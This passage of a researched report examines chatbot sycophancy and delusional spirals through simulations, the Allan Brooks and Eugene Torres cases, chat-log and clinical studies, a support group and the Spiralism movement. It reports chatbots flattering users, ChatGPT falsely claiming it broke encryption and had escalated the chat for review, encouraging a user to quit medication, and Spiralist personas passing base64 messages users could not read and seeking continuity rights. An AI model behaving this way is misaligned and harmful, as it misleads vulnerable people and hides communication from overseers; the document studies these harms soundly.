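To apply the rule, the user needs an idea of how the chatbot picks its replies. A "naive" user assumes that every reply is impartial. To this user, an item against vaccines has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so seeing one multiplies the user's odds of "dangerous" by 1.5. Seeing an item in favour of vaccines divides those odds by 1.5.

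Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point. The arithmetic below uses the paper's settings but does not appear in the paper.

A naive user at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and each net confirmation (confirmations minus contradictions) multiplies those odds by 1.5. Eleven net confirmations bring the user to 98.9%, and a twelfth passes the 99% threshold, with odds of about 130 to 1, though no single item was strong evidence. A chatbot that answered a dozen messages in an evening could supply all twelve.

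### Naive and informed users, inventing and factual chatbots

The researchers tested two remedies. The first was a strictly factual chatbot, which can choose which true items to report but never misreport one. The second was an "informed" user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and estimates π and the answer together from the replies. The table shows how often users became 99% sure of the false answer, compared with users of an always impartial chatbot.

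| User | Chatbot | Result as the sycophancy rate π rises |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Can invent | Rises to 50% of conversations at π = 1; significantly above the impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 |
| Naive | Strictly factual | Lower, but still rises with π; significantly above from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Can invent | Much lower; significantly above from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from about 0.6 |
| Informed | Strictly factual | Lower than for naive users, but rises with π; significantly above from π = 0.2 |

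At π = 1, an inventing chatbot's replies repeat the user's opinion and carry no information about the world, and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented items at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users too, but significantly less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero, which suggests that agreement adds to the harm caused by invention.

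The strictly factual chatbot misleads by selecting which facts to present. When the user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can support it unless both items favour the truth. Each item does so with probability 3/5, so both do 36% of the time. The chatbot can therefore support the false opinion in 64% of these rounds, while an impartial chatbot does so in 40%. Selection also increases the chance that the chatbot can support the true opinion when the user voices it, to 84% from 60% for an impartial one.

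At first, these effects cancel out. A user who is 50% sure of the false answer voices each opinion equally often, and 40% of the items they hear favour the false answer, as with an impartial chatbot. But if chance pushes their belief in it above about 71%, they voice it so often that most replies support it. A user who starts at 50% passes that point after hearing three more items for the false answer than against it. If conversations had no time limit, about 15% of naive users of a fully sycophantic, strictly factual chatbot would eventually become 99% sure of the false answer, compared with 0.8% of those using an impartial one. Stopping after 100 rounds would slightly lower both figures.

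Two items is also a very small number to choose from. With ten true items, the same chatbot could support the false opinion in more than 99% of the rounds in which the user voiced it, and would behave almost like one that makes up facts. The web holds far more than ten facts about any popular conspiracy theory.

One experiment on people suggests that this kind of selection matters. Ye and colleagues report that Rathje's team separated the effects of validating language from those of one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. Determining whether telling a chatbot to be truthful protects its users requires experiments that test that instruction directly.

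Informed users do better because they can discount what they hear. If the chatbot invents support for almost everything they say, they soon notice and stop learning from it, which explains the decline at high values of π. It is harder to notice when a chatbot selects which truths to present, since even an impartial chatbot would often agree with the user. Chandra and colleagues found that the factual chatbot was more dangerous for informed users than the one that invented support. They compare this with a known result in economics, that a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

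The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title fits the informed user better than the naive one, who calculates perfectly but misunderstands where the replies come from. The informed user's assumptions are correct, which limits how often they can go wrong. When such a user becomes 99% sure of an answer, they are wrong at most 1% of the time. If they start at 50%, they will become 99% sure of a false answer in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates they thought possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from trusting the chatbot too much. A small risk could still affect many people, and Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

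### When a group pools its chatbots' answers

The simulation's arithmetic for one user also applies to a forum. Suppose three members each start out 50% sure of the sabotage theory, ask their own chatbot about it, and get four confirmations. Each alone would be about 84% sure, since 1.5⁴ gives odds of about 5 to 1. If they post all twelve confirmations and treat them as independent, the group reaches 99%. Each member also sees two other people who seem to have checked the theory separately.

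Multiplying the odds in this way is correct only if the items are independent given the true answer. The members' items are not independent, because all three members voiced an opinion they shared from reading the same thread, and each chatbot's reply depended on what its user had said. If the chatbots could invent freely and did so whenever it helped them agree, the twelve confirmations would have appeared whether or not anyone had sabotaged the substation. The confirmations would then be no evidence about sabotage, and the group should still put its probability at 50%.

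Replies from a strictly factual chatbot are still somewhat informative, because supporting items are easier to find for a true theory. With two items to choose from, a fully sycophantic chatbot finds support 84% of the time if the theory is true and 64% of the time if it is false. Each confirmation should therefore multiply the odds that the theory is true by 1.31 instead of 1.5, and twelve confirmations would justify 96% confidence. With ten items, the multiplier falls to about 1.006, and twelve confirmations justify only 52% confidence.

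Even the 96% figure is correct only if the members posted every answer. If the theory is false, the two-item chatbots will have produced about seven contradictions along with the twelve confirmations. A chatbot contradicts the theory only when it has nothing supportive to report, so each contradiction is strong evidence and should divide the odds by 2.25. Including all seven should lower the group's confidence to about 8%. Answers in which a chatbot failed to agree are therefore the most useful ones to post. The QAnon board that praised ChatGPT's account of Michael Flynn and disliked Grok's preferred answers that agreed with it.

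The members may also be counting the same evidence more than once. If all three used the same chatbot and it found the same web pages, the group's twelve items include only four distinct ones, which is no more evidence than one member had alone. In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, users make a similar mistake when they treat a chatbot's summary of their own opinions as new information.

Groups can also reach false certainty without a chatbot or any dishonesty. Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, simulated networks of up to 1,000 agents estimating a number whose true value was 0.5. Each agent honestly reported its estimate and how uncertain it was, and fully trusted any report it accepted. But it accepted only estimates within a certain range of its own, and that range narrowed as it became more certain. Each accepted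 estimate made the agent more certain, so it began to reject estimates it would once have accepted. Most estimates moved towards 0.5, but some agents became certain of a wrong value.

Larger networks made this worse, because even an agent with an extreme estimate could find others who shared it. In small networks, agents who accepted only very similar views often ran short of like-minded partners, and their confidence grew less. A sycophantic chatbot could remove that shortage. Someone whose idea is rejected by everyone in a forum of fifty people can get agreement from a chatbot instead of finding a bigger forum.

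Madsen and colleagues call their agents free of error, which is too generous. After the start, the agents receive no new information about the number, only one another's estimates, yet they all become certain, which is possible only because they count the same information repeatedly. They also never account for having chosen their sources because those sources agreed with them. This is a numerical version of what Nguyen calls bootstrapped corroboration. Echo chambers can also form in other ways. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes models in which they form without anyone changing whom they listen to, provided the network is already divided into clusters.

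The remedies in Madsen's simulations helped only partly. When one agent in five was "Socratic", meaning it sought out others with different views, similarity between connected agents fell by only about 2%. Broadcasting the true value to everyone reduced the number of extreme beliefs, but each broadcast had less effect than the last because the agents had become more certain by then. A forum that wants to check its members' chatbot transcripts should therefore do so early.

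### How far the assumptions can be stretched

Chandra's simulated user starts out considering two answers equally likely, whereas most people initially think a conspiracy theory is very unlikely. A naive user who starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs 29 net confirmations to reach 99%, and at first would hardly ever voice the theory for the chatbot to confirm. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the risk. The model is therefore better at explaining how an undecided person becomes certain than how a strange idea arises.

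Having only two answers also makes evidence seem stronger than it is, because any item against one answer supports the other. In reality, the van might fit sabotage, a routine repair and a film crew equally well, and a user who considered all three would learn nothing from it. On the other hand, a real chatbot, unlike the simulated one, can suggest details and suspicions that the user had not thought of.

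The user also has no other source of information. Suppose instead that a user who is nearly certain of the false answer also reads impartial items elsewhere and takes them at face value. If the chatbot is factual but always sycophantic, two outside items per reply are enough to pull the user back towards the truth on average. If the chatbot always invents support, the user needs more than five. Ordinary reading could therefore prevent many spirals, but not in someone who has stopped trusting outside sources or who spends most of the day talking to the chatbot.

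The model's least realistic assumption is that users voice opinions at random, since few people argue for a theory in seven messages out of ten and against it in the other three. If naive users always voiced whichever answer they currently thought more likely, the strictly factual, fully sycophantic chatbot would lead about 27% of them to false certainty instead of 15%, again with no time limit. Users who asked questions without revealing an opinion would give the chatbot nothing to agree with. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the model by adding users' own biases, their liking for flattery and the quality of sources. In that version, beliefs can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional.

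The simulations show that a spiral is possible without foolish reasoning, false statements or any intent to deceive. They cannot show how common spirals are, because their results depend on numbers that nobody has measured in ordinary use: how strong each item seems to the user, how far the user trusts the chatbot, how much else the user reads and how often the chatbot's replies are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite 50–70% as a rough guide to the rate of sycophantic replies. That figure comes from the test of factual objections that ranked Gemini worst, and models may select evidence for a conspiracy theory at a different rate than they give in to factual objections. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these studies, so even an accurate measurement from 2025 might not describe the chatbots people use now. An estimate of how common spirals are would have to start from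 real conversations, including the many in which the user did not become more certain.

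## What the delusion cases show about one user and a chatbot

Several people who came to believe something false during long chatbot conversations have given the transcripts to journalists or researchers. Unlike a simulation, a transcript records what a real person typed and what the chatbot replied. But it can't show what that person would have believed without the chatbot, which is what experts mostly disagree about.

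### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. The conversation moved on to physics, and ChatGPT called one of his remarks "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks, he spent 300 hours on a theory that ChatGPT called "Chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT, which he had renamed Lawrence, wrote that it had used the theory to break standard encryption. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security to warn them.

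*The New York Times* obtained Brooks's full chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's analysis. Brooks had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. He asked over 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. The mathematician Terence Tao was not persuaded by the formulas and programs, because they mixed the technical meanings of words with looser ones. ChatGPT had first written real code to attack the encryption, but when this made little progress, it falsely reported success.

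Brooks hadn't finished high school, couldn't check the code, and had relied on ChatGPT for years for recipes and advice. This makes it easier to understand why he believed the results it faked, which would have misled anyone who trusted it.

The belief also became self-reinforcing. Only one of the people Brooks contacted replied, and ChatGPT told him that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. The silence should have lowered his confidence, but this explanation made it seem to support his theory. ChatGPT later told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable". Brooks also sent screenshots to his best friend, Louis, who got caught up in the story along with other friends, so the theory briefly had a small community.

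Brooks eventually described the whole theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "approaching 0%". Yet when the *Times* gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the conversation, both continued much as ChatGPT had. The newspaper attributes the difference to Brooks having given Gemini the entire story at once. A model continuing from the middle works from text in which both speakers have already accepted the theory.

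After Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the complete chats and found this claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was possible. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler also said that OpenAI already had software that could detect the excessive validation, but had not connected it to its other safety measures.

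The public evidence about Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, relies more on his own account. He had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), another reprint from the *Times*. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that people live in a computer simulation. Longreads (2025) quotes ChatGPT telling him that the world "was built to contain you" and that he was waking up. Ha (2025), in *Spiraling with ChatGPT*, adds that ChatGPT called him one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake people. It encouraged him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends, which he did.

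The blogger Gruber (2025) fairly objected that the *Times* had shown ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but had no evidence that it caused them. Torres had no history of mental illness likely to explain a break with reality, but he was already taking ketamine, which can make the world seem unreal by itself. The quoted replies are much better evidence of what ChatGPT wrote than of Torres's state of mind when he first asked about the simulation.

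### Nineteen people's chat logs

In the largest close study of such conversations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats (81%) were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify the model for nine participants. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. One person started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Some players of The Beast also lost track of where the game ended, but that game had moderators who could tell them.

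The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels for messages. One code marks messages where the user says the chatbot is a person, and another marks messages where the chatbot claims that others admire the user. The researchers couldn't label every message by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. Most codes applied at a score of 7 or higher, but codes about self-harm and violence required at least a 9.

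To check this, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the people agreed with one another at 0.613, and Gemini agreed with the majority at 0.566. Gemini's label matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. Half of the 560 were messages that Gemini had already marked as positive, so its accuracy across the full logs could be quite different. Its accuracy also varied by code, and kappa was only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

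By this count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Markers of sycophancy appeared in over 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's introduction, and in over 70% according to the caption of a chart that averages across participants. Both figures count summarising what the user has just said as a marker, although a summary need not be sycophantic, and 36.3% of chatbot messages contained one. The 37.5% of chatbot messages that gave the user or their ideas some grand significance are stronger evidence of sycophancy. One described a user's idea as future "multibillion-dollar IP".

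The researchers also tested which topics went with longer conversations. For each message, they estimated how many more messages would follow, using a regression that can be written as

ln(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (position in conversation)

The code is 1 if it applies to a message and 0 if not, so a conversation continues about eᵇ times as long after a message with the code as after one without it. Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. After claims of sentience, they continued more than 50% longer, on the most likely reading of the paper's wording. Chatbots' claims about their abilities and about the grand significance of users' ideas were also associated with longer conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within three messages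 and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

These results don't show that talk of love or sentience kept people in the conversation, because somebody who has become attached to a chatbot will probably both say so and stay longer. The data support little beyond the paper's heading for this part of its discussion, which says that chatbots' tactics "may be leading to excessive use".

When users in the logs expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts, with 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

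The participants volunteered because they or their families thought a chatbot had done harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group, and GPT-4o may have praised millions of other people just as extravagantly who never came to believe anything strange. To find out whether flattery distinguishes the harmful conversations, researchers would need logs from people who used the same model just as heavily without being harmed. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these logs and cannot classify a conversation as delusional.

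### How people get into a spiral and out again

Some of the same researchers interviewed nine people about their conversations with chatbots for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026). The participants came from an online community for people who have been through a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks. One first used the chatbot "as a resource tool" and gradually moved to emotional venting, while others drifted into role-play or long projects. They often worked with it on complicated subjects while it praised them. Some began to treat it as an intellectual authority, and several came to think it was alive.

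Participants published work they had done with the chatbot, contacted strangers about it or tried to patent it. They also lost sleep and money. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster on the same interviews, describes them rejecting relatives' concerns. Chatbots offered what one person called a "shortcut to being remembered", and the poster also mentions a "midlife crisis". Such needs may help explain why a flattering reply affects some people more than others.

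The interviews include less about how spirals end. In a section of the poster headed "the break", people called themselves "stupid" or said they had been wrong. One took up activities unrelated to technology, and another asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Brooks needed a second chatbot to get out of his. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching language models to feel empathy, began to doubt this when he saw Brooks on CNN and recognised the same claims.

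The interviewees were recalling events they already considered a mistake, which makes it easy to remember doubts or warning signs as clearer than they were. Moore and colleagues say that many of them were also participants in the log study, so the interviews can't count as independent support for it. By April 2026 the interviewers had spoken to six more people.

### Newer models and simulated users

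GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may respond differently. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in conversations with users simulated by another language model. The researchers took common features from 40 reported cases and had Claude Opus 4.6 use them to create 30 fictional people, each with one of three beliefs: that the AI was sentient or divine, that the user had received a spiritual mission, or that the user's emotional bond with the AI was real and essential. Each conversation had 16 turns and ended with the simulated user talking about self-harm or harming others.

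Each fictional person also had conversations in which they expressed the same distress but no delusion. Comparing the two sets shows how much the delusion itself changed the replies. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations in total, had a language model score them, and checked a sample of the scores against human judgements.

With the standard prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open-weight model from Meta, did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53–61%. In the matching conversations without delusions, all six models stayed below 6%.

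The delusion also made some models less likely to suggest help when the user talked about harm. OLMo-3-7B recommended professional or other support at least once in 66% of the ordinary conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested help more often when the user was deluded.

When told to assess the user's distress before replying, the weaker models rated it as moderate almost as often with a delusion as without one, so they were not simply missing it. Their replies suggested that the problem came from repeatedly accepting the user's premise. In delusional conversations, longer runs of acceptance went with fewer suggestions of help (a correlation of −0.44), while in conversations without a delusion they went with slightly more (0.26). Aquilina and colleagues call this "narrative debt". Sympathy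 for the user's feelings went with fewer suggestions of help in both kinds of conversation, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Models supported delusions less when told to look for delusional beliefs and then decide how to respond, but not when told to assess the user's distress. However, they were unreliable at spotting these beliefs. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones.

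The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude are encouraging, but the conversations were short compared with Brooks's 5,000 exchanges. The test also didn't cover beliefs about persecution or scientific discoveries like his, and its simulated users were openly distressed. A cheerful person with a new theory of numbers shows fewer warning signs. In March 2026, Psychiatric News reported less encouraging results from Elaine Shen and colleagues. Every version of ChatGPT they tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts too often for clinical use. GPT-5.5 may be better than the versions they tested, or the two teams may have had different standards.

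### How common such cases are

Hospital records are a better guide than news stories to how often such cases occur, because the total number of patients is known. Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025. Petrova (2026) explains in *AI and mental health* that they looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions got worse in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots constructively, to learn about their symptoms or for company.

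The latest estimate comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the study in October, and Psychiatric News summarises it in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of 215,712 people who received mental health care at the center between December 2022 and April 2026, Bergson and colleagues classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The Danish figure for worsened delusions works out at about 0.02%, which is close given how much the two searches differed.

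Both figures are probably too low. Doctors in Denmark did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers found only patients who happened to mention one. Lee (2026) makes the same point about Vanderbilt in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*. People like Brooks, who never went to a psychiatric hospital, would not be counted. The figures also cover psychiatric patients rather than chatbot users, so they can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users are affected.

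OpenAI published a much larger number in October 2025. It estimated that at least 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 out of 800 million, showed signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. But people with these conditions use chatbots too, so the figure would be above zero even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse. It is therefore an estimate of how many people might be at risk.

The number of harmful cases in the Danish records rose over time, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connected this with the model's sycophancy. Sycophancy may have contributed, but the time after the release makes up over half of the study period, and far more people were using chatbots by then. Doctors had also started to hear about "AI psychosis" and may have been more likely to record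 it.

### Cause, trigger or subject matter?

These cases have three main explanations. A chatbot may cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. It may trigger or worsen them in people who are already vulnerable. Or it may only supply the subject of delusions that would have developed anyway.

People with psychosis have long had delusions about new technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of an "influencing machine" that patients believed had invisible wires connected to their beds. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* gives radios, satellites and implanted chips as later examples. Vanderbilt had 28 patients with delusions about AI and no record of using a chatbot, the same number as it had with chatbot-linked psychosis. AI may well have been only the subject of these 28 patients' delusions. That explanation fits Brooks's case poorly because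 his chatbot, unlike a radio or satellite, drafted a letter to a security agency and reported that it had broken an encryption standard.

The idea that chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability has the most clinical support. Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 cases into four categories. According to Lee, the chatbot was an "amplifier" of existing distorted ideas in 18 cases, a "catalyst" of new symptoms in three, and the object of the delusion in about six. If each patient had only one label, that leaves one case in which the chatbot was a "co-author". In the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, 60.7% of these patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 17.6% of patients whose chatbot use seemed neutral. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* compares chatbots with other triggers of psychosis in vulnerable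 people, such as taking a strong drug or losing a partner.

Early illness may also lead people to use chatbots more. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, so the records could show some association even if the replies did no harm.

Knowing whether the chatbot use or the delusions came first doesn't always settle what caused the delusions. Enya Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages beginning three months before they took her to hospital. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived with delusions of grandeur. She also had a fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians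 considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

The claim that chatbots cause delusions in healthy people rests on a few patients, including Vanderbilt's three catalyst cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old with no known history of psychosis. But everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode, so a person with no history may still have been vulnerable.

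Experts also disagreed about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The therapist's view better fits the DSM-5's description of delusions as fixed beliefs, since Brooks kept asking for a reality check and gave up the theory after one outside opinion and some argument. If the therapist is right, Brooks's case is weak evidence that chatbots cause mental illness but good evidence that they can give a healthy person a false belief that takes over their life. The latter matters more for belief communities, since most of their members are not ill.

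In *AI Psychosis?*, Halassa raises the further possibility that media coverage has taught people to blame AI for their distress. This could affect what they say in interviews and surveys, but it can't explain what Brooks typed in May 2025, before the *Times* published its first report on such cases.

Two recent accounts describe the process without attributing it to a single cause. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, borrows the old psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two closely connected people. In this account, the user's habits of thought and the chatbot's tendencies reinforce each other. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with a stronger version, which becomes part of the chatbot's context and makes it more likely to agree again. Their simulations support the idea by showing that such a loop can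 occur, but they don't show that it happened to any patient. The *Times* experiment is some of the best evidence for the chatbot's half of the loop, because Gemini rejected Brooks's theory when given a fresh description of it but went along with it in the middle of a conversation.

*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, June 2026) describes a related hypothesis called the "amplification spiral", which combines three features of chatbots: they copy a user's way of speaking, produce highly personal material, and avoid contradicting the user. On this account, copying builds trust, and the personal material makes the story seem to be about the user's own life. Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create 'Amplification Spiral' that Could Trigger 'AI Psychosis'* notes the researchers' warning that no reported case has established causation. A useful test would compare the harm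 from all three features together with the harm from sycophancy alone.

In both accounts, user and chatbot build the delusion together, but Vanderbilt seems to have had only one "co-author" case. Clinical notes seldom include the conversation, so a doctor may record that a chatbot agreed with a patient without knowing how much of the story the chatbot invented. A planned study by UCSF and Stanford could help by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records (UCSF, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). If the logs have dates, researchers could check whether symptoms got worse before or after particular replies.

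In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. Brooks is also suing. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

### The Human Line Project

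Brooks helps moderate a support group run by the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has also supplied researchers with chat logs. Etienne Brisson founded the project in 2025, aged 25, after someone close to him spiralled while using ChatGPT and a court ordered weeks of hospital treatment. Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that the support group grew from four people to nearly 200 by late 2025. Some members had been deluded themselves, and others were friends or relatives of people who had. The project had also collected almost 250 accounts of harm.

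New members write an introduction and read those of others. Many find that a chatbot told somebody else, in nearly the same words, that they were uniquely qualified to make a discovery and had a duty to protect people. Nicholls had found this persuasive when he thought it was about him, but it was no longer evidence that he was special once he knew that ChatGPT gave other people similar praise. Forum members who pool their chatbots' agreement with one shared theory can become falsely certain, but these members' transcripts support incompatible claims, because several people cannot each be the only one chosen to save the world.

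This works best for people who have already begun to doubt. Some members go back to their chatbot for a few days and then return to the group, and the moderators make sure they know they can. Early on, people who still fully believed would join and post long, often AI-generated messages about their discoveries, or argue that their fantasies were real. Moderators now speak to applicants by video before admitting them. They have also given relatives separate channels, so that people whose families are in crisis don't have to listen to someone who still half believes.

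Brooks says mathematical and scientific delusions are easier to break because someone can sometimes disprove them. Spiritual beliefs and conspiracy theories are harder. "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" he asks. Some people no longer need ChatGPT because they see their delusion in everything, much as QAnon followers learned to see owls and horned skulls in music videos. Brooks gets about as many emails from people who insist he was right all along as from people who want to escape their delusions.

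The group's members share an account in which a chatbot drew people into a spiral, and those who have lost a job or a marriage have reasons to prefer it to other explanations. That makes the group a belief community in some respects, and its screening could keep out people who would disagree. But outsiders can check its central claim, that chatbots gave many users the same false assurances, against the transcripts. The group has not published figures on how many people it has helped or how many would have recovered anyway.

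## Spiralism, a belief community built on chatbot text

Members of the Human Line Project often stop trusting their chatbot when they see that it praised somebody else in nearly the same words. In 2025, other users noticed similar resemblances between their chatbots' messages and welcomed them. Their chatbots had begun writing about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, and when users passed messages between two of them, each described the other as awake. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* credits the software engineer Adele Lopez with coining the name "Spiralism".

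Spiralism is the clearest known case of private chatbot conversations growing into something like a shared doctrine. Most information about how it developed comes from Lopez, and much of the press coverage repeats her account.

### From an awakening to a project

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* arranges the events by month, from April to August 2025, though Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that she chose the order partly to tell the story. In April, a Reddit account, often one that had long been inactive, would start posting about ChatGPT. The user would later report having "awakened" the chatbot or say that an entity had "emerged".

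Many of these conversations were long and personal, and the user asked the chatbot about its identity or consciousness. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism* (2026) connects this with research at Anthropic on open-weight models. Emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about the model's nature moved these models away from their usual assistant persona much more than coding and writing conversations did. Repeatedly asking a chatbot who it really is may therefore cause the change in persona that the user then discovers.

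Some people encountered Spiralism without looking for it. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a 53-year-old woman named Small, who used ChatGPT to work on screenplays. In spring 2025, during what she remembers as ordinary writing, ChatGPT generated messages claiming that it had been with her "through lifetimes" and that she was 42,000 years old. She thought this was crazy, but ChatGPT kept repeating the claims and she came to feel that they might be true. OPB describes her as living in "spiral time".

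In May, users began to post on behalf of their personas. A typical post had a few lines from the user followed by a long manifesto in the persona's name. *Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote for the non-profit CivAI in March 2026, gives an example from a Reddit forum about AI. The post opens as a person's account of an unsettling experience, then includes the line "I, Nexis, wrote it." Users called themselves and their personas "dyads" and signed with both names, often adding symbols and a grand title. They posted less about their earlier interests. Many of the relationships became romantic, and in others the user and the persona called each other friend or brother.

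In the next stage, users began projects such as writing seeds, starting a website, publishing a treatise or campaigning for AI rights. One "AI Bill of Rights" listed ten rights, including a right to memory and continuity and a right to refusal and silence. Lopez's first essay describes projects as a very consistent development, but according to CivAI, about 30% of cases led to one. Most of the people she tracked never started a project, so her stages describe the most committed users better than the typical user.

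By July some accounts were posting only chatbot text, all over Reddit. Moderators of general forums removed it, so users set up their own subreddits, where they could also let their chatbots talk to each other. A user would copy a comment written by someone else's chatbot, paste it into their own chatbot, and post the reply. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

In one such exchange the pasted messages switched to base64, a standard code that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. People can't easily read base64, so the two users presumably no longer knew what they were passing back and forth, but any computer can decode it. Lopez decoded the text and found a set of rules against violence and coercion. A later message contained a publicity plan, with three short posts a day on X, a daily Reddit comment and two articles a week on Medium. New recruits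 were to paste a seed into several chatbots and report what happened. The plan is weak evidence of an organisation, because a chatbot can write one in seconds for a group that has no recruits.

### Seeds, spores and shared words

A seed can call up any persona of the Spiralist kind, while a "spore" stores a particular one so that its user can recreate it in a new chat or in another company's chatbot. If a user's persona had a name, a way of talking and a poem it wrote in May, a seed might produce a different awakened persona, but the user would need a spore to get the original back. Users shared spore-making guides that people without technical knowledge could follow. Most users kept their spores for personal use, though some spread them widely.

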